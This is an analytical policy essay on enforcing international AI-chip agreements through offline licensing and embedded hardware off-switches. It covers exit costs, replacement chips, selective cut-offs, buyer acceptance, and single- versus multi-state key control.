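Industry and at least one lawmaker disagree about whether such a system is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). They put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it, but the company's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes his account more believable. Ansari considers software timing checks achievable in the near term and cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, costing under $1 million over several years.

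Foster also plans a stricter bill for 2027. According to Infobae, it would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. He has not yet published the text, so it is unclear who would issue the licences or what would happen when one expired.

### Offline licensing, step by step

Research groups led by Onni Aarne and Gabriel Kulp proposed offline licensing in the early 2020s as a way to enforce export controls. Petrie's 2024 paper worked out a minimal version that a manufacturer might deliver as a firmware update:

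1. A regulator writes a small file that names one chip, gives the licence a number and sets an allowance, such as 10¹⁵ clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work). It signs the file with its private key.
2. When the chip starts, it confirms that its firmware is genuine and recent.
3. It looks for a licence and checks that the file names this chip, has a higher number than any licence used before and carries the regulator's signature.
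4. It permanently records the licence number, so that nobody can use the file again, and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

The scheme is "offline" because the chip doesn't need a connection to the regulator. The owner can request licences by email and load them by hand. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up the example allowance in about eight days. In a variant that Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip would run at 1 percent of its normal performance instead of stopping.

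Regulators would have to decide how long each licence lasts. Short licences allow a quick cut-off, but the chip needs somewhere to record each one. Petrie suggests using spare bits of a memory that can be written only once, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of them. With 100 bits, one per licence, and a five-year life, each licence would have to last at least 18 days. An owner could save up licences before breaking an agreement. The regulator could limit this by issuing new licences only after receiving signed proof that the chip had used its old ones.

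A firmware lock is quick to develop, but a single faulty release or stolen signing key might let owners bypass it on thousands of chips without opening any of them. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take three months and that deployment was possible within a year. No manufacturer has announced such a lock.

### Embedded off-switches

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, moves the lock from the firmware into the circuits. Thousands of small "security blocks" would be spread across the chip, each controlling some simple operation that the chip needs, such as addition or the routing of data. Every block would work separately:

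1. When the power comes on, the block's allowance is zero, so its part of the chip does nothing.
2. The block generates a large random number, called a nonce, which it will not use again.
3. The chip's owner passes the nonce to whoever authorises use.
4. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
5. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into the circuit and increases its allowance.
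6. The allowance falls with each operation, and the block stops its part of the chip at zero.

Petrie's design is a "deadman's switch", which stops the chip unless someone keeps approving its use. Petrie chose it because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to an offline chip in an unknown location. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 percent of an H100's transistors.

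The blocks make physical attacks laborious because an attacker would have to disable most of them on every chip without damaging the circuits beside them. For 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, that means more than 50 million successful edits.

Under the same design, someone who destroyed every copy of the authoriser's keys would permanently disable the chips, and someone who stole the keys could license any chip. Petrie proposes backups in several places, keys that several parties must use together, and different keys for different batches of chips. Licences would last for days, leaving time to restore a broken connection or deliver licence files on a storage device.

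As of April 2026, Ansari rated hardware off-switches as still needing research and development. He cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would then take about four more years for enough chips to have them.

### Exit cost

*Exit cost* is what a state loses by withdrawing from an agreement. It keeps a state in the agreement only if the state expects the other members to impose the loss and thinks the loss would outweigh what it would gain by leaving. Similarly, a buyer concedes to a supplier only when it expects to lose more by refusing than by conceding.

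An owner of AI chips that leaves an agreement and loses the maker's support is much less affected than an F-35 operator would be. A large data centre has thousands of nearly identical chips and runs without the maker's engineers. When a chip fails, staff can replace it or keep using the others, and the chips can keep running on old software.

A chip's value also depends on how much computing power other states have. An old aircraft can still defend an oil terminal, but a state competing to build the most capable AI system falls behind rivals that keep getting new chips, even if all its own chips still work. Refusing to supply new chips to a state that leaves the agreement therefore puts it at a growing disadvantage.

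| What others withhold | Can they do it now? | When the state would feel the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware and driver updates | Yes | Gradually, as new software stops supporting its chips |
| New chips | Yes | Over months, as rivals add theirs |
| Rented computing abroad | Yes, where providers' governments agree | At once |
| Renewal of offline licences | No, the chips do not have the lock | When the current licences run out, in days or weeks |
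| Renewal of embedded off-switch licences | No, nobody has built the circuits | Within days, or as soon as the chips lose power |

### A worked example

Suppose a state leaves an agreement and can no longer buy chips, while its rivals' computing power keeps doubling every D months. If a fraction f of the state's chips fails each year, its computing power after t months, relative to its rivals' and to where it started, is

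S(t) = 2^(−t/D) · (1 − f)^(t/12)

If D is 10 months and f is 9 percent, then after 20 months the rivals have four times as much computing power, and about 85 percent of the state's chips still work. The state's relative position is 0.25 × 0.85, or about 21 percent of what it was. Without any failures it would be 25 percent, so almost all of the decline comes from the lost supply. With failures included, the state's position halves in about nine months.

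Both inputs are assumptions. The nearest published figure is for the largest AI training runs. Their computing power has grown more than fourfold a year over the last decade, doubling in under six months, according to O'Gara and colleagues. A country's total stock of chips probably grows more slowly, because developers have also made runs longer and devoted more chips to each. The table shows the state's relative position after 20 months under other assumptions.

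| Rivals' computing power doubles every | No chips fail | 9% fail each year | 18% fail each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10% | 8% | 7% |
| 10 months | 25% | 21% | 18% |
| 20 months | 50% | 43% | 36% |

Doubling the failure rate changes the result far less than doubling rivals' growth rate. The state would keep half of its relative position in the main example if its own factories let its stock double every 20 months, after allowing for failures.

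The 21 percent figure measures how far a state falls behind in a race, but some agreements would have a different concern. If states agree not to build a system because it would be dangerous, a state that leaves still has 85 percent of its chips after 20 months and may need no more than that to build the system. Better algorithms would reduce the computing power it needed. An agreement that limited the growth of computing power would also weaken the penalty. If the other states kept to the limit after one left, that state would still have 85 percent of its relative position. The others would have to resume building to punish it, which might defeat the purpose of the agreement.

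An expired licence avoids these problems because it disables the chips the state already has. With the eight-day allowance in Petrie's example, the state's computing power would fall to zero, or to 1 percent in the milder variant, within about a week of its last licence. Such a penalty could be a deterrent if four premises hold.

### Stopping chips that the owner wants to keep running

Several existing systems are evidence that suppliers can stop AI chips from working. SpaceX blocked Starlink terminals in Russian hands. Under its On Demand scheme, Intel sells some processors with functions that stay locked until the customer buys a licence. Many computers will not start if their firmware lacks the right signature. Offline licensing would combine features that already work separately.

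But these systems have had an easier task. A Starlink terminal is useless without SpaceX's satellites. An AI chip needs little more than electricity and cooling, so the lock has to be in the chip, where the owner can attack it for years. Ansari recounts that researchers repeatedly broke SGX, an Intel technology meant to protect data even from the owner of the machine. A check is also useless if the device works without it, as Deye inverters reportedly did when they had no internet connection.

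The large number of chips helps both a state trying to unlock them and those trying to keep them locked. Outsiders cannot buy an F-35 to study, but a state with 100,000 chips could destroy hundreds while learning how to unlock one. If it found a flaw in the firmware, it could unlock the rest with little effort per chip, but if the method required editing circuits by hand, it might never unlock enough to matter.

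Petrie's 2025 design is aimed mainly at a secret private project with about $1 billion to spend. He treats a state that openly attacks its own chips as a harder case. A state leaving an agreement would fall into that category, since it would no longer need to hide its attacks. The premise is therefore more plausible for smugglers, companies and smaller states than for a state with its own chip industry.

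### Replacing the lost computing power

The concentration of chipmaking supports the premise that a state could not replace its chips in time. As of 2023, TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominated the production of advanced processors, and all three depend on ASML. A state whose chip licences lapsed would also have almost no time to adapt. Turkey, whose aircraft failed gradually, held out against the American embargo, while Ukraine accepted a ceasefire proposal soon after it lost American intelligence.

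Long-term precedents are less favourable. In 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as "ITAR-free", after the regulations they avoided. A former congressman who voted for the law now considers it a mistake. He argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the chip bills would repeat it, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

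His figures show that China has a partial substitute, but they count chips rather than computing power, so they do not show how good it is. They also do not show that export controls caused the growth, since Beijing would probably have supported Huawei anyway. Still, Huawei's chips would carry no foreign lock unless Beijing agreed to one. China would therefore lose less by leaving a licensing system limited to American designs than would a state such as Brazil or Malaysia, which has no comparable industry.

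Chips made before the lock existed would be another substitute, though their importance would fade quickly. If the world's computing power doubled every 10 months and every new chip had a lock, unlocked chips would provide a quarter of the total after 20 months and less than 4 percent after four years. A state planning to leave the agreement could collect unlocked chips, so the agreement would need a record of who held them.

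### Singling out one state

Cutting off users selectively looks easier with AI chips than with the F-35, whose operators share a pool of parts. Each offline licence applies to a single chip, so a regulator could renew a million licences and refuse to renew ten thousand others. The closest precedents are the F-35's mission data files and SpaceX's list of approved terminals in Ukraine.

The difficulty for a regulator who wants to disable a state's chips is knowing which ones it holds. Huang told senators that smuggled chips had reached China through "our customers' customers' customer". Reliable location checks would help, which is one reason some supporters of a future agreement want the Chip Security Act to include a permanent register. The bill's March text allows the Commerce Department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user but does not require it.

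A chip's location is also a poor guide to who uses it. A data centre in Malaysia may serve Chinese, American and Malaysian customers on the same machines. Disabling its chips would cut off all of them, while a company from the targeted state could rent computing power elsewhere. Regulators would need to combine licences with rules on renting, as the United States has begun to do. Every country with large data centres would have to cooperate, and some might profit by refusing.

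### Getting buyers to accept the feature

Buyers accept heavy dependence when the product is much better than the alternatives. Denmark bought more F-35s during its dispute with Washington, and Pakistan accepted monitors for its F-16s. Some of Nvidia's customers have reacted similarly to Fleet Intelligence. Richard Rudometkin, vice president of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an American company with a regional hub in Malaysia, told Martin that if the tool helped his customers get approval for chips, "by all means, we're going to do it". He also complained that the new American rules added more compliance work for honest customers.

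But Rudometkin was talking about a tool that reports a chip's location, and he sells chips. A government deciding whether to let foreigners stop its data centres would have more to lose. China discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 partly because it suspected the chip had such a feature and partly for commercial reasons. The ITAR-free satellites show that even friendly buyers may prefer a product that a foreign government cannot control.

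In August 2025, Nvidia argued against kill switches partly on the grounds that there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). This objection is strongest against hidden features. Parties to an agreement would know about the lock, could examine its design and might accept it in exchange for chips they could not otherwise buy. Nvidia's warning about hackers still applies to a disclosed lock.

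No precedent covers the most important case, in which the seller accepts the same restriction as the buyer. American forces fly the F-35, but no foreign government can ground their jets by withholding data. If only importers' chips needed licences, importers would see the agreement as an export control. If American data centres also needed licences that other states could refuse to renew, importers would have more reason to accept the agreement, but the United States would have much less.

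### Control by one state

The simplest arrangement would be for one supplier state, in practice the United States, to issue or refuse licences. That state could build on existing export controls, act quickly when it found a violation, and avoid negotiating with a rival over who held the keys. Fewer people would also have access to the keys.

Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement to be political, because it would give one state leverage that many others would refuse to accept. The Starshield speed cap shows why, since Ukraine could not tell whether the reason was technical, commercial or political. A state whose chips stopped working during a trade dispute would face the same uncertainty. If it expected the supplier to use licences to press unrelated demands, it would gain little from keeping the agreement, so the threat of disablement would no longer give it a reason to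 comply.

The supplier might also fail to use its power when it should. Washington has rarely punished buyers for misusing American weapons, and it might be equally reluctant to shut down an ally's data centres, especially if American companies rented space in them. A single supplier could also leave the agreement and keep all of its own chips running.

### Control by several states

Petrie suggested in 2024 that several regulators might have to sign each licence, for example two-thirds of an approved group. If n states hold keys and a licence needs k signatures, any n − k + 1 of them can stop a chip by refusing to sign. Suppose five states hold keys and each independently misses 2 percent of renewals because of outages or administrative mistakes.

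| Signatures needed | How many states can stop a chip by refusing | Renewals that fail by accident |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | Any one | 9.6% |
| 4 of 5 | Any two | 0.4% |
| 3 of 5 | Any three | Under 0.01% |
| 1 of 5 | Only all five together | Practically none |

If every state has to sign the licences, one hostile government can stop everyone's chips, and frequent accidents would do the same. If one signature is enough, a state that leaves the agreement can sign its own licences and faces no penalty for leaving. Requiring three signatures avoids both extremes, but a departing state could keep its chips running if two allies also signed. Two allies could protect a state from an unfair shutdown in the same way, so any voting rule that prevents abuse also makes some violations easier.

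Ansari rates control by several parties as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype, and designers have not settled who would hold the keys or what should happen when a signatory does not respond.

States would also have to trust the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers how rivals might come to trust a shared design, in which a separate processor inside a tamper-proof case controls the AI chip. Experts from every side could review an existing design, though it may contain a subtle weakness that somebody has hidden. The rivals could instead develop a new design together and justify each choice. Or each bloc could build its own control processor, and every device would contain both and lock if they disagreed. Each processor would block a backdoor in the other, but the device would need extra hardware and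 be more likely to fail.

Aarne and Petrie think each bloc could make the tamper-proof cases for the other's chips, since it would have a reason to make them strong. They don't think this could work for the processor that checks licences, because a deliberate flaw there could let the bloc that made it restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways.

Inspectors would also have to watch production. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart about one finished device in a thousand. If a factory slipped 1,000 altered chips into its output, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one, and with 5,000 altered chips the chance would exceed 99 percent. A hundred altered chips would probably go undetected, but that would be too few to train a leading AI system. The method works only if inspectors can see the factory's whole output, so a separate secret production line would defeat it.

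This is hardest to guarantee in the states that make the chips. A state that only buys chips would lose its computing power when its licences lapsed, but one that controlled a chip factory could start making chips without locks and would lose only the time that took. Signatures from several states would therefore bind the main suppliers less than everyone else, unless each supplier also depended on something abroad that the others could withhold. The United States does, because its leading chip designers rely on factories in Taiwan, and those factories rely on machines from the Netherlands. But the Dutch and Taiwanese governments may be unwilling to use that position against the United States, because both depend on it for their security.
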